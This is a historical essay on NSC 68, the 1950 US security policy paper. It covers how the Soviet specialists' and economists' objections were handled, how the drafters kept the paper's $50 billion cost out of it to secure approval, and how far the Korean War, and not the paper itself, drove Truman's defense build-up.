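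Bohlen worried about what officials would infer from the phrase. The new paper stated that if Moscow could not disrupt Western rearmament by soft methods, there was a strong possibility that it would start a preventive war. Bohlen traced this conclusion to the false assumption about Soviet aims. A government that wants above all to conquer the world will take great risks to do it, but those risks look foolish to one that mainly wants to stay in power.

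### "The Bases of Soviet Action"

The fullest statement of this view is Bohlen's later paper, *The Bases of Soviet Action*. He wrote it in response to the National Security Council's October 1951 request for a reappraisal of its policies. The Korean War had begun more than a year earlier, so the paper cannot show exactly what he thought in April 1950.

Bohlen began with features of the Soviet system that he thought nobody seriously disputed. The Soviet Union was a heavily armed dictatorship in which a few men made the decisions. It was "fundamentally and unappeasably hostile" to any society it could not control, and moral scruples would not stop its leaders from using force. He thought these facts were enough to show that the United States must not let the Soviet bloc gain a decisive military advantage. He could therefore support rearmament without first proving that Moscow had a plan to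 conquer the world.

Next he looked at how the regime had behaved since 1917. Lenin had seized power in a country that met none of the conditions Marxist theory required for socialism, and he soon found nothing in the theory about how to govern it. Whenever doctrine and power had conflicted since then, the regime had chosen power. Stalin's policies had been "completely opportunistic", Bohlen wrote, "but by necessity, not by design". The Soviet leaders had never yet sacrificed the interests of their own state to the world revolution.

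He declined to say whether they wanted power for its own sake or as a base for a later revolution. He argued that the difference did not matter for the foreseeable future, because in either case they had to protect the base first. A general war would endanger it by straining an overburdened economy and Moscow's control of the satellites, increasing defections and, most seriously, shifting the balance between the Communist Party and the army. Expansion was also dangerous without a war, because a Communist government that Moscow could not control might become an enemy, as Tito's in Yugoslavia had.

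Bohlen thought that Soviet leaders took their doctrine quite literally when they analyzed capitalist countries, and that this could lead them to misjudge how other governments would react. A regime that avoided serious risks could therefore still start a war by misjudging the risk. His examples of misjudgment were Finland, which the Soviet Union had invaded in 1939, and Korea.

He then listed four conditions, all of which would have to be present before the Soviet Union was likely to take or support open military action against territory outside its bloc:

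- Gaining the territory would directly and significantly improve the Soviet strategic position.
- Moscow could bring it under total control.
- Conditions inside the territory would at least allow the attack to pass as part of a revolution or civil war.
- Open force would not carry a major risk of a general war involving the Soviet Union.

Bohlen added that Moscow would not necessarily act even if all four conditions held. An invasion of western Europe would not meet the last condition, since the United States had promised to defend its allies there. The list closely fits the attack on South Korea, but Bohlen drew it up after that attack, which makes it less impressive as a prediction.

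### What Bohlen conceded

Bohlen conceded one large point to Nitze's side. He wrote that if the Soviet leaders felt they could deliver a "decisive" first blow against the United States without serious risk to their own regime, it "must be accepted as probable" that they would attack. He said there was no important disagreement about this. NSC 68 infers intention from capability in nearly the same way in its fifth chapter.

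But Bohlen set a high standard for such a blow, which a footnote defines as one that "renders the enemy incapable of further serious action". The drafters had tied their date of 1954 to serious damage, a much lower standard, so Bohlen's rule does not support their date. He also presented the rule as an assumption for planning, and said the purpose of such an exercise was to find "the best—or least bad" assumption on which the United States could safely base its own conduct.

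He also came close to the drafters' view in another passage. He argued that the regime needed the threat of "capitalist encirclement" to justify its iron discipline at home, so it could never have calm relations with the outside world. He traced its expansionist tendencies to a wish "to push the edge of freedom farther and farther away". NSC 68 likewise held that the Kremlin could not tolerate the mere existence of free countries.

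### What the three men shared

Kennan and Bohlen both thought that the regime put its own survival first and expanded when it could do so at little risk. American Heritage's *The Great Foreign-Policy Fight* similarly summarizes Kennan's long telegram of 1946 as portraying the Russians as cautious opportunists driven by an old sense of insecurity. Thompson's view is less well documented. In 1949 Kennan sent him a paper on Soviet policies and American defense arrangements. Thompson, in *Memorandum by the Deputy Director of the Office of European Affairs*, called it "an excellent statement of the situation" and about as far as the department could officially go in estimating the likelihood of war. This shows that he agreed with Kennan's general reading of Moscow a year before NSC 68, but not that he rejected the reading in the draft.

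Nitze claimed that NSC 68 made the same point about survival. In 1975 he told McKinzie that the paper ranked the continuation of Communist rule first among Soviet objectives, the security of the Soviet Union second, and worldwide expansion third. The order of aims in the paper's third chapter broadly supports his account.

The main disagreement was over how the Soviet leaders' wish to stay in power would affect their behavior. NSC 68 argued that fear for the regime drove expansion. Bohlen agreed that this fear created some of the pressure to expand, but he thought it would also restrain the leaders wherever expansion might bring a general war. Two people could therefore agree on the order of Soviet aims and still expect very different behavior.

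The specialists also disagreed with one another, most of all about weapons. Kennan had opposed developing the hydrogen bomb and wanted the United States to promise never to use atomic weapons first. Thompson had told a meeting in December 1949 that one American objective was "to prepare for a hot war", and his complaint about the draft was about how much money would be spent and on what. Bohlen thought rearmament was plainly necessary, at least by the time of his later paper. They also disagreed about ideology. Kennan had called it a "fig leaf" in 1946, while Bohlen believed it could lead Moscow into serious mistakes.

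### Where the phrase "categorically omitted" comes from

The strongest version of the charge, in an online encyclopedia's article on NSC 68, is that the analysis of Kennan, Thompson and Bohlen was "categorically omitted". The article attributes to all three the view that Stalin mainly wanted tight control of his country and its satellites and had no plan for global domination.

The article gives no clear source for this. The only footnote in the paragraph follows a quotation from Acheson at the end, and it is unclear whether the editors meant it to cover the specialists as well. Elsewhere the article lists Bohlen as a member of the study group, so by its account he helped write the paper and was also one of the people it ignored. The article also reports that senior officials reviewed and criticized the draft.

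Northern Virginia Community College's *Notes on NSC-68*, another popular version, quotes the same encyclopedia but says that Acheson "overruled Kennan and Bohlen". This is closer to the evidence because it implies that Acheson knew about their objections. But it leaves out Thompson and suggests that Acheson formally ruled between two opposed positions. The documents show a less orderly process, in which comments arrived when the draft was nearly finished.

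Nothing in the three men's papers suggests that they wrote a joint assessment for the drafters to leave out. Kennan wrote his own memorandum, and Bohlen alone wrote "The Bases of Soviet Action". When Thompson commented on Kennan's paper in 1949, he said he was writing separately "to give you an independent judgment". The encyclopedia's summary describes Bohlen's and Kennan's arguments reasonably well, but it credits Thompson with an argument he did not make in his comments on NSC 68.

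### What happened to their views

The charge that the specialists were left out combines four separate claims, and they do not all have the same answer.

| | Kennan | Thompson | Bohlen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he consulted? | Yes, though his February memorandum never reached Acheson | Yes, in writing, in the last days of drafting | Yes, as an outside critic |
| Did the text change? | Perhaps, in the order of Soviet aims | Not on his main points | Perhaps, in the order of Soviet aims |
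| Did NSC 68 record his disagreement? | No | No | No |
| Could Truman have known of it? | Not from NSC 68 | Not from NSC 68 | Not from NSC 68 |

The second row is the hardest to settle. NSC 20/4 had named world domination as the ultimate Soviet objective, while the third chapter of NSC 68 begins with the Kremlin's aim of keeping power at home. Since Kennan and Bohlen had both complained about the language on Soviet objectives, the drafters may well have chosen the milder opening to satisfy them. Nitze described the order of the objectives in his interview but did not explain how the group arrived at it. If the opening was a concession, it was a small one, because the next sentence presents the desire for power as a reason for expansion, and the chapter title, "The Fundamental Design of the Kremlin", stayed in the Drew and Nitze text. Bohlen was still objecting to the idea of a design fifteen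 months later.

Thompson's suggestions are easier to trace. He had wanted the passages from NSC 20/4 at the beginning of the paper, but the text that Drew and Nitze reprint still has them in the conclusions. The paper also kept its recommendation for much higher military spending without adding the survey of existing programs that he thought it needed. Leaving out this criticism did little harm, because Truman noticed the gap himself and asked for the missing programs and costs on 12 April.

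The critics of NSC 68 are right on the third question. NSC 68 does not mention, even in a footnote or annex, that the department's Soviet specialists disagreed with any part of it. It gave the opposite impression. Nitze told McKinzie that it reached Truman "with the endorsement of everybody involved in the business", and he named the Joint Chiefs, the service secretaries, Acheson and Johnson among those who had approved it. He did not need the specialists' signatures. His memory was imperfect, since he also placed Truman's approval of the conclusions in April instead of September, but he clearly regarded the unanimous endorsement as an achievement.

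Truman could have learned about the doubts in other ways. He saw Acheson regularly, and Acheson had Thompson's memorandum and knew Kennan's general position. Truman had also received the weekly review of October 1949, which played down the effect of the Soviet bomb. Fordham reports that someone had underlined the relevant passage in red in the president's copy, so Truman had probably seen the calmer view before. But the review was six months old by April and contained no reactions to NSC 68, which had not yet been written when it came out. Unless Acheson or another adviser told him, Truman had no way of knowing that Thompson doubted the need for a very great increase in spending, or that Bohlen objected to the paper's account of what the Kremlin wanted.

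## How were objections kept from changing the paper?

NSC 68 might have faced more powerful opponents than the Soviet specialists. In September 1949, officials who wanted a small military budget headed the Defense Department, the Bureau of the Budget and the Council of Economic Advisers. Truman sided with them on 30 September by approving cuts in military spending. Within about six months, two of the three had left or were leaving those posts, and the third, Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, had signed NSC 68, which contradicted his own program to cut military spending.

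### Who was still in office?

Fordham sorts eleven of Truman's advisers by whether they favored a small or a large budget, and compares their positions in September 1949 and April 1950. All four on the "small budget" side were in weaker positions by April.

| Adviser | Post in September 1949 | Position by April 1950 | Link to NSC 68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwin Nourse | Chairman, Council of Economic Advisers | Resigned in November 1949 | None, since he left before Truman ordered the review |
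| George Kennan | Director, Policy Planning Staff | Counselor | Indirect, through the earlier dispute over spending |
| Frank Pace | Director, Bureau of the Budget | Secretary of the Army | Probable |
| Louis Johnson | Secretary of Defense | Still in office, but much weaker | Direct |

Nourse had told the National Security Council that large deficits when business activity was high were as much of a risk as the diplomatic and military dangers. He resigned after a conflict over military spending with Leon Keyserling, another member of the Council of Economic Advisers, who then became its acting chairman. Charles Murphy, a White House colleague, recalled that when people asked how much the country could afford to spend, Keyserling usually answered, "I don't know, but you haven't reached it yet."

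Fordham counts Kennan's replacement among the steps Acheson and his allies took to weaken their opponents. Kennan thought two or three Marine divisions would be enough for the military side of containment, and Acheson preferred Nitze's view. But Nitze replaced Kennan a month before Truman ordered the review, so Acheson cannot have made the change to protect NSC 68, which nobody had begun writing.

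Pace's case is more suspicious. He had started the move to cut the military budget from $15 billion to $13 billion, and he still held that opinion after reading NSC 68. He reportedly quoted figures to Nitze on how much federal spending the economy could stand. On 26 March Under Secretary of State James Webb showed the paper to Truman, who was on vacation in Key West. At the same meeting Webb asked him to move Pace out of the Budget Bureau, suggesting that Pace would make a good Secretary of the Army. Truman agreed. The story comes from an interview Webb gave thirty years later, but three of Truman's former aides also took part and none of them contradicted him. Fordham calls the evidence linking Pace's transfer to NSC 68 circumstantial. Pace's successor, Frederick Lawton, stayed out of the argument and sent a subordinate to the meetings.

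The official history of the Office of the Secretary of Defense concludes that Johnson, in cutting budgets, "was doing the job that Truman wanted him to do". Truman still seemed content with the cuts in March. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of State* (1950), a congressman told Acheson on 21 March that the president was relying on a projection in which military spending fell to $9 billion by 1953. The story had reached Acheson at third hand, but it suggests that the drafters were still far from persuading Truman.

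### A defense secretary outside the review

Truman had made Acheson and Johnson jointly responsible, but only Acheson followed the work closely. *America's Cold Warrior* argues that Nitze classified the draft as top secret partly to limit its circulation and, above all, to keep it off Johnson's desk. Nitze wrote in his memoirs that Johnson knew almost nothing about the group's deliberations. Johnson had himself made cooperation harder by requiring all contact between the State Department and the armed services to go through his office. Everyone knew the rule was unworkable, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

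Johnson was represented by General James Burns, his assistant for foreign military affairs, who was supposed to stay fully informed and attended the meetings of 27 February and 10 March. Either Burns told Johnson little or Johnson paid little attention. The drafters expected Johnson to oppose them and made no special effort to brief him, but they could not have hidden the project from the Defense Department, because its officials were helping to write the paper.

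Those officials had an objection of their own at first. According to the official history of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Truman Landon, who represented the Chiefs in the group, initially put forward optimistic assumptions about the military balance that fitted the existing budget. Members of the Policy Planning Staff took a darker view. After a debate, the officers accepted that view and stopped trying to stay within the budget ceiling. The drafters overcame this objection by argument, as one would hope. But the armed services also stood to receive most of the money, so Landon's colleagues had less reason than Pace or Johnson to keep resisting.

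### The consultants

Between 27 February and 20 March the group heard from six people who had no part in the drafting. Oppenheimer came first, then James Conant, the president of Harvard, on 2 March. Chester Barnard, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, and Henry Smyth of the Atomic Energy Commission appeared together on 10 March. The last two were Robert Lovett, a banker who had been Under Secretary of State, and the physicist Ernest Lawrence. Four of the six were scientists, and none was a specialist on the Soviet Union.

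Oppenheimer agreed that the United States had to make a greater effort, but he found several "gaps" in the draft. In the State Department's minutes he calls it "somewhat less than candid" about the enormous differences between kinds of military strength. The draft did not distinguish clearly between forces the country must always have ready and resources it could draw on once war began. The distinction mattered for the budget because a country that can safely rely on its factories needs fewer divisions in peacetime. He also asked whether the United States could build up enough other strength in five years to give up first use of atomic bombs.

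Barnard liked the draft better, but he thought it underestimated what the American economy could do in wartime and how much information Russians passed among themselves informally. According to the State Department's record, Nitze replied that the paper as it stood had "a tendency to over-estimate Russian strength and under-estimate Russian weaknesses", and that the group was redrafting the fifth chapter for that reason.

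Smyth saw no harm in trying negotiations before the build-up, even if they were likely to fail, because a failure would make the situation clearer to the American people. Nitze answered that talks would succeed only if the United States could lead from strength. He also feared that Moscow might make superficially attractive offers, and that rejecting them would divide Americans.

Fordham argues that the group wanted these men's support more than their advice. The men could influence public and elite opinion, and the final version changed little in response to their comments. Some of them saw their role the same way. Lovett called for "a much vaster propaganda machine" and wanted to enlist schools, colleges and churches. Barnard proposed a panel of five or ten respected citizens who would see all the government's material and assure the public that it could trust the conclusions.

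The Joint Chiefs' history instead describes the consultants' comments as penetrating and reports that the drafters included them in the final version. Each account is partly right, because the consultants added subjects to the paper but did not change its recommendations. The final version has a chapter on atomic weapons, which Oppenheimer had found missing from the draft, and it discusses Soviet weaknesses at length, as Nitze had promised. But the drafters considered and rejected a pledge not to use atomic weapons first, and they kept negotiation subordinate to the build-up.

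Barnard's panel could have become a real check. Barnard wanted the president to appoint its members and the Senate to confirm them, with "no strings attached" to their right to publish their own conclusions. A panel with that freedom might have refused to endorse the program. Oppenheimer had suggested a similar group, which would prepare the facts for the public after hearing that the drafters might have missed something.

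### Fourteen minutes on 22 March

The review group arranged to brief both secretaries on the afternoon of 22 March. In a memorandum that day Nitze proposed that Acheson begin by stressing that the White House had ordered the study. Nitze and Landon would then present it together, so that Johnson would hear the case from an Air Force general as well as from the State Department. The group had written a two-page summary for Johnson, but he was too busy to read it.

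Johnson opened by complaining that this was the fourth time the State Department had brought him into a meeting without giving him a chance to read the papers. When Nitze started to outline the conclusions, Johnson interrupted and refused to hear them. He accused the department of having already prepared a press release announcing that State and Defense agreed on higher military spending. Acheson and Nitze denied this and said they had only written a cover story that the meeting was about NATO. The meeting ended after fourteen minutes.

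Johnson had a reasonable complaint about procedure. The Joint Chiefs' history suggests that he expected only the list of questions and assumptions he had asked for in February, and instead received recommendations that would end his economy program. But by losing his temper, he gave up his best chance to argue about the substance. James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, told Truman what had happened. Truman telephoned Acheson, outraged at Johnson's conduct, and told the group to carry on.

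Johnson then left for a meeting of NATO defense ministers in The Hague, a trip Acheson had known about when he scheduled the briefing. On 29 March the group began circulating a nearly final text, which reached the Joint Chiefs two days later. The committee advising the Chiefs wrote that there was "no other practicable course" that would achieve American objectives. The Chiefs endorsed the report on 5 April, and within a few days of his return Johnson had it with their approval and that of all three service secretaries. He signed it and told Truman that he based his recommendation on these officials' favorable opinions, which did not necessarily mean that he had been persuaded himself.

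The Chiefs also asked for changes, and got all of them in about two days. They proposed the passage on covert measures to encourage revolt in selected satellite countries. They also asked that Truman receive the long staff study, not just the shorter report the group had drafted from it. So the text could still be changed in early April, when Thompson was asking for a survey of existing programs. The drafters accepted suggestions that extended the program but not one that might have shown that a smaller program would be enough.

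Nitze and his colleagues also won over members of the White House staff before Truman came back from Florida. Murphy, the president's special counsel, was so impressed by the paper that he stayed home for a day to study it, and on 5 April he spent nearly two hours with the drafters. Matthew Connelly and Harry Vaughan, two aides who might have sided with Johnson, were still in Key West. Fordham concludes that Truman heard few dissenting voices, and that rejecting the report would have meant repudiating most of his economic and foreign policy advisers.

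### The missing price

The drafters had a fair idea of what their program would cost. According to the Joint Chiefs' history, the drafters informally agreed that the military budget should rise from $13 billion to $35 billion or even $50 billion. At a 1953 seminar with Acheson, Nitze said the group had concluded that the whole security effort required about $50 billion a year, starting at once and continuing for several years. If the paper had contained such a figure, he said, "we never would have gotten the concurrences that we did get".

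This admission greatly reduces the value of the signatures. An official who approved "a substantial and rapid" build-up might have had $18 billion in mind, or $50 billion, and Johnson's approval did not commit him to either. Acheson also said that the omission "was not an oversight". Air & Space Forces Magazine links this remark to the risk that discussing funding would make the report less likely to be accepted, which agrees with Nitze's account. Nitze also attributed a second reason to Acheson, that the policy should be settled before the means. That order makes sense only if the policy is affordable at any likely price. A price nearly four times the military budget of the time was bound to affect whether people wanted the policy.

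In his memoirs, *Present at the Creation* (1969), Acheson wrote of the need to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'". He was explaining how to get a divided government to act, and he wanted to move the departments beneath Truman as well as Truman himself, though people often quote the remark as a confession that he and Nitze deceived the president. A little later in the memoirs, he defended making his points "clearer than truth" in the speeches he gave around the country in 1950. He had told the congressman about this campaign on 21 March, saying that he would drive home the same basic points each time and trust that the influence would spread.

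But Acheson saw both tasks as persuasion, and a president who has asked for a reexamination of policy needs something other than persuasion. The remark is good evidence that Acheson valued force over qualification, but it does not show that he believed any particular claim in the paper was false.

### Thorp and the economic gap

Willard Thorp, the Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs, sent Acheson his comments on 5 April, two days before the report went to Truman. The draft claimed that the Soviet Union was steadily reducing the gap between its economic strength and that of the United States. Thorp thought the evidence indicated that "the actual gap is widening in our favor".

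The online encyclopedia that accuses the drafters of omitting the Soviet specialists also reports that Thorp put the American advantage in steel in 1949 at 2 million tons. That figure was most likely the difference in growth, since NSC 68 puts total American steel output almost 60 million tons ahead. Thorp also suspected that housing took a larger share of Soviet investment than NSC 68 assumed, which would leave less for industries that could support a war.

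NSC 68's own figures help explain the disagreement. The paper estimated that the Soviet Union devoted nearly 40 percent of its resources to defense and investment together, and the United States about 20 percent. Investment alone was roughly 26 percent of Soviet resources and 13 or 14 percent of American. But the American economy was $250 billion and the Soviet economy $65 billion, so the United States was still investing about $34 billion a year and the Soviet Union about $17 billion.

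Both sides could therefore be right. Suppose the Soviet economy grew by 8 percent in a year and the American economy by 3 percent. The Soviet Union would add $5.2 billion and the United States $7.5 billion, so the Soviet economy would grow as a proportion of the American one but fall further behind in dollars. Over several decades the proportion matters more. For a paper about the danger in 1954, Thorp's measure was at least as relevant, because a country buys bombers and radar out of its actual output.

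Neither Acheson nor Nitze seems to have answered Thorp in writing. The finished paper still says that the Soviet Union will steadily narrow the American economic lead, because it is investing proportionately more, though a large American advantage is likely to remain. The passage does not mention that Thorp, the department's senior economic official, thought the lead was growing. His point did not address the drafters' main worry, however, because a rich country can still be badly prepared for war. *Excerpts from NSC-68* (1950) includes their claim that the Soviet Union "is widening the gap" in preparedness.

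### Schaub and the "free world"

Lawton sent William Schaub, a Budget Bureau official, to the meetings in his place. Schaub gave Lay his comments on 8 May, a month after Truman received NSC 68, and his objections went far beyond cost.

Schaub found it hard to believe that the Soviet Union was approaching military superiority. The American air force was better in quality and had far more of the bombers and trained crews needed for an offensive. The United States had many more atomic bombs, and its navy was so much stronger that he thought a comparison pointless. Its allies were recovering with American help. It also had alliances with countries on the Soviet border, while the Soviet Union had no ally within thousands of miles of the United States.

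His comparison is weakest on armies, where the drafters credited the Soviet Union with 175 divisions, and most of it covers 1950, not 1954. But it shows how much the result depended on which forces one counted. Oppenheimer had raised the same problem in February, when he asked the group to distinguish between kinds of military strength.

Schaub also attacked the contrast between freedom and slavery as a "neat dichotomy" that did not describe the real world. He asked whether people were free in Indochina, then under French control, or in the Philippines, under a corrupt government. Most of the peoples whose support Washington and Moscow were competing for were not free by American standards. He argued that many were attracted to Communism because their own governments were despotic or corrupt. He thought the paper's gravest error was to underplay economic and social change. If he was right,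 sending weapons to such governments would do little about the cause of the trouble and might make it worse.

Fordham finds no sign that these comments affected the committee working on NSC 68, most of whose members had more standing than Schaub. The Council of Economic Advisers, now under Keyserling, sent its own comments the same day. It worried about how Congress and the public would receive the program but did not question the basic goals.

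### Did clarity require leaving the objections out?

Acheson's defenders can reasonably say that a paper meant to force a decision has to be clear. Truman's government had been putting off a choice between its commitments abroad and its budget, and a paper that weighed every doubt might have given it an excuse to delay further. Even some critics accepted this. Hare raised serious questions about Soviet overextension, but told Webb he "would not suggest that the paper be revised" to include them and asked only that people bear them in mind.

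The critics also had a second chance, because Truman did not approve the report at once. He said he would not "buy a pig in a poke", and on 23 May he encouraged budget officials to raise any questions they had. Schaub kept his seat, and State Department minutes list him as present at a meeting on the program on 22 August 1950.

But in April Truman had asked the National Security Council about programs and costs, which encouraged people to work out the conclusions more than to reopen them. Acheson regarded NSC 68 as national policy from April onward, and Murphy was soon preparing a presidential speech based on it. By the August meeting, two months into the Korean War, the first item was what "utmost urgency" meant for the speed and size of the build-up. Schaub could still object there, but his doubts about the military balance and the "free world" were no longer on the agenda.

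NSC 68 could have included a short statement of disagreement and still been clear. It could have stated in one sentence that Thorp thought the economic lead was growing, and given Truman the $50 billion figure in another. Including Thorp's view would have left the recommendation intact. The drafters might well have lost some signatures if they had included the figure, which would mean that they got those signatures by leaving it out.

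## Did NSC 68 cause the military build-up?

American defense spending almost quadrupled between fiscal years 1950 and 1953. Truman received NSC 68, which called for a build-up, in April 1950, and North Korea attacked South Korea eleven weeks later. The two events are too close together for the spending totals alone to show which one raised the budget. The order of decisions is more useful because it shows what Truman was prepared to spend before the attack and when he sent the large requests to Congress.

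### What the government asked for and what it spent

Popular accounts often mix three kinds of figure. A request is what the president asks Congress for, an appropriation is what Congress allows the government to commit, and an outlay is what the government has paid out. They can differ widely because the Air Force may order a bomber in one year and pay for most of it over the next two or three.

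The federal fiscal year then ran from July to June. Fiscal 1950 ended five days after the attack on South Korea, so it is a good measure of spending before the war. The figures below come from the Census Bureau's *National Defense and Veterans* and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | Defense outlays | Share of national output | Share of federal outlays | Active-duty personnel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
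| 1950 | $13.7 billion | 5.0% | 32.2% | 1.46 million |
| 1951 | $23.6 billion | 7.3% | 51.8% | 3.25 million |
| 1952 | $46.1 billion | 13.2% | 68.1% | 3.64 million |
| 1953 | $52.8 billion | 14.2% | 69.4% | 3.56 million |

Budget requests changed sooner and more sharply than outlays. For fiscal 1950, Johnson's predecessor James Forrestal had asked for about $18 billion and received $13.3 billion, according to TIME's *Why Was the U.S. Unarmed?* (In the letter that Drew and Nitze cite, he asked for $16.9 billion.) For fiscal 1951, Truman at first requested $13.9 billion, and *The Charlotte News* reported that Congress added $350 million for air power. After the supplementary requests, the defense budget for that year came to $48.2 billion, about three and a half times the original request. Outlays rose by 72 percent in the same year, so the claim that the budget tripled at once is true only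 of the money the government could commit.

Truman asked for about $60 billion for fiscal 1952. In a message of 30 April 1951 (Truman Library, 1951), he expected to spend $39.5 billion of military funds that fiscal year. The Census Bureau's total is higher, probably because it covers more than the armed services. The next request was smaller. TIME's *Baffle of the Budget* reports that Robert Lovett, by then Secretary of Defense, settled for about $49 billion, apparently for fiscal 1953, although the services thought the planned build-up required $10 billion more. Outlays still rose that year because the government was paying for earlier orders.

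### The spring of 1950

Truman asked for cost estimates on 12 April, and the committee that worked on them first met on 2 May. According to Drew and Nitze's volume, the committee aimed to finish by 1 August and asked the agencies for a "rough five-year projection".

Two days after that first meeting, a reporter asked Truman whether he planned a greatly increased defense budget for the following year. "The defense budget next year will be smaller than it is this year," he replied, according to the transcript in the Truman Library's *The President's News Conference* (1950). He added that the government was continually cutting it and was "not alarmed in any sense of the word". He also said that the world situation was much better than in early 1946.

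Three weeks later Truman would no longer repeat this. Fordham reports that on 23 May he told budget officials the NSC 68 program was "definitely not as large as some of the people seemed to think". On 25 May a reporter reminded him of his earlier statement. According to the transcript, also at the Truman Library (1950), he answered that the budget was under consideration and that he would discuss it once he had all the facts. He said it already had a ceiling but refused to give the figure.

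The first program figures arrived at the end of May in the National Security Resources Board's *Comments on NSC/68 Programs*. The board, which planned for wartime mobilization, proposed to spend $3.6 billion on civil defense in 1954 alone and to build up a $6 billion stockpile of materials such as copper and rubber. Foreign aid would cost roughly $5 billion to $7 billion a year. The Defense Department had supplied a military figure only for fiscal 1950, $13.7 billion, so the board had to make its own assumptions about a future war to plan for civil defense. It assumed that the armed services would need 16 million people, about eleven times as many as they had.

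The same memorandum reports that, seven weeks after Truman received NSC 68, the officials who were supposed to carry it out still disputed its main premise, the danger of a Soviet attack. The agencies accepted that the country needed a military build-up sufficient to deter attack, but they did not agree that a Soviet attack was possible by 1954, or by any date. The board thought Moscow might well attack by 1954, and it wanted the government to settle the question before anyone went further with programs and costs.

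### Requests after the invasion

On 19 July, Truman sent Congress his first message about a build-up. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, Johnson approved an increase in the Army from 630,000 to 834,000 soldiers, and Truman requested another $10 billion. The Navy would grow from 238 combat ships to 282, and the Air Force from 48 wings to 58. Truman also asked for $4 billion in military aid, mostly for the NATO countries, which were far from the fighting.

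By 22 August the officials working on NSC 68 were worried that their program was too small. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council* (Lay, 1950) records that, after a long debate over the term "utmost urgency", they generally agreed that the draft programs would not meet NSC 68's objectives quickly enough. They especially doubted the military programs, and Defense officials undertook to produce new plans and cost estimates. The group also asked for two more weeks and decided to concentrate on realistic figures for fiscal 1951 and 1952.

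The committee finished its report, NSC 68/1, on 21 September. It put the cost of all programs at $35.3 billion in fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953. These totals included foreign aid, civil defense and stockpiling as well as the armed forces. The drafters warned that the figures were not final and that they had not had time to examine the programs' material needs thoroughly. On 30 September, Truman approved the conclusions of NSC 68 as policy for the next four or five years and put off a decision on NSC 68/1.

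In November, Chinese forces drove the United Nations armies back from the Chinese border. Truman asked for another $16.8 billion. George Marshall, who had replaced Johnson, and the Joint Chiefs moved the 1954 force targets forward to June 1952. Truman approved the revised programs on 14 December in NSC 68/4, the National Security Council's *United States Objectives and Programs for National Security* (1950). In it, he called them a guide for "making an immediate start" and ordered a review of how to enlarge them and speed them up.

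The cost table prepared for that decision has an empty row for the American armed forces, with a footnote that the Defense Department would supply the numbers. Truman approved the programs eight months after asking for costs, without a final figure for the most expensive one.

### The dispute over Korea

Newman, who described the fight over NSC 68 as long and bitter, thinks the paper would have had no influence without the Korean War. The standard account is similar. The Council on Foreign Relations' *TWE Remembers NSC-68* suggests that without the war, the debate might have faded and the paper might have been largely forgotten.

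Samuel Wells and Melvyn Leffler give more weight to outside events generally. Fordham quotes Wells as calling the shocks of 1949 a "series of hammer blows" that led directly to the writing of NSC 68. Wells thinks the administration would not have approved any major increase without the Korean War. Leffler puts less weight on the Soviet bomb and includes Europe's continuing dollar shortage among the causes. He also plays down NSC 68 itself and argues that Truman would not allow higher military spending before the Korean War.

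Fordham disagrees about both the shocks and the war. Nitze had wanted more money since the spring of 1949, when he and European officials estimated that a force able to stop a Soviet attack at the Rhine would cost $45 billion. He feared that Congress would provide only $1 billion in military aid. In August, Keyserling told Truman that the economy could support whatever military spending was vital. Both men held these views before Truman announced the Soviet atomic test.

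This is good evidence that the events of 1949 didn't convert anyone important to rearmament. But those events still helped produce NSC 68, because the review that followed the Soviet test gave Nitze an official occasion to argue for a policy he already favored.

Fordham's second argument is that Truman had accepted rearmament before 25 June. Besides Acheson's and Murphy's belief that NSC 68 was already policy, he has several pieces of evidence:

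- After the National Security Council discussed NSC 68 in April, Johnson reportedly told Defense officials that his economy program was dead and that he and Truman had shaken hands on it.
- The White House brought forward the deadline for cost estimates so that Truman could use them in a speech planned for early June.
- In May Truman made Keyserling the permanent chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, after six months of hesitation.
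- On 8 June Truman welcomed a proposal that Averell Harriman, a senior diplomat, should coordinate the "implementation" of parts of NSC 68. Harriman started work on 16 June.
- Acheson and the White House were already looking for Republican support in Congress. They brought in John Foster Dulles as a consultant and invited leading Republicans to informal evenings, which many refused to attend.

Truman's promise of a smaller budget on 4 May is the hardest fact to reconcile with this argument. He had reasons to mislead reporters, because he was keeping his plans secret and most members of Congress wanted more cuts. But he could have refused to answer, as he did on 25 May. He had probably not decided on an increase at the beginning of May and had accepted some increase by the end of the month.

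The more important uncertainty is how large an increase Truman had in mind. None of Fordham's evidence shows that he had accepted anything like $48 billion, and the remark to budget officials on 23 May suggests a much smaller sum. He also had no military program to approve, because the Defense Department had not supplied one. The speech planned for June could hardly have included a reliable cost estimate. Fordham himself says nobody can know whether Congress would have agreed to rearm without the Korean War.

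The timing of Truman's budget requests supports Wells on this point. Truman made his large requests after the North Korean attack and again after the Chinese one. The December request accounted for more than a third of the final budget for fiscal 1951. No comparable increase followed when he received NSC 68 in April, and he made the first supplementary requests two months before he approved it in September. According to Drew and Nitze's volume, participants recalled considerable opposition to the program's cost until the North Korean invasion.

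The Korean War changed budgets and also opinions about Soviet aims. The official history, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy* (Poole, 1998), explains that Moscow's willingness to approve an open attack seemed to show that it might really have a master plan for world domination. The agencies that had disagreed in May about a possible Soviet attack could now use NSC 68 to interpret an actual war.

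Newman's claim is therefore too strong, and so is Fordham's if it means Truman had already chosen the build-up that followed. Without the Korean War, Truman would probably have asked for a modest increase and had trouble getting it through Congress.

### What the country gave up

Truman had won the 1948 election partly on the Fair Deal, his program of social legislation. At a meeting in November 1949, his aide Stephen Spingarn listed repeal of the Taft-Hartley Act, which restricted labor unions, among the "top musts" for Congress, along with national health insurance and new farm subsidies. His list of urgent bills from a meeting on 31 May 1950 omitted all three. Congress had not passed any of them, and both meetings had worked from the same printed list, so Fordham believes the White House dropped them to make room for rearmament. NSC 68 had recommended deferring "certain desirable programs"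 if necessary.

This is plausible, but Fordham infers the motive from the two lists. The White House may simply have given up on bills that Congress was unlikely to pass in an election year. At the 4 May news conference, a reporter asked Truman whether Senator Claude Pepper's primary defeat was a defeat for the Fair Deal. Both explanations could be true, because an administration that needed conservative votes for defense would have had another reason to drop bills that conservatives hated.

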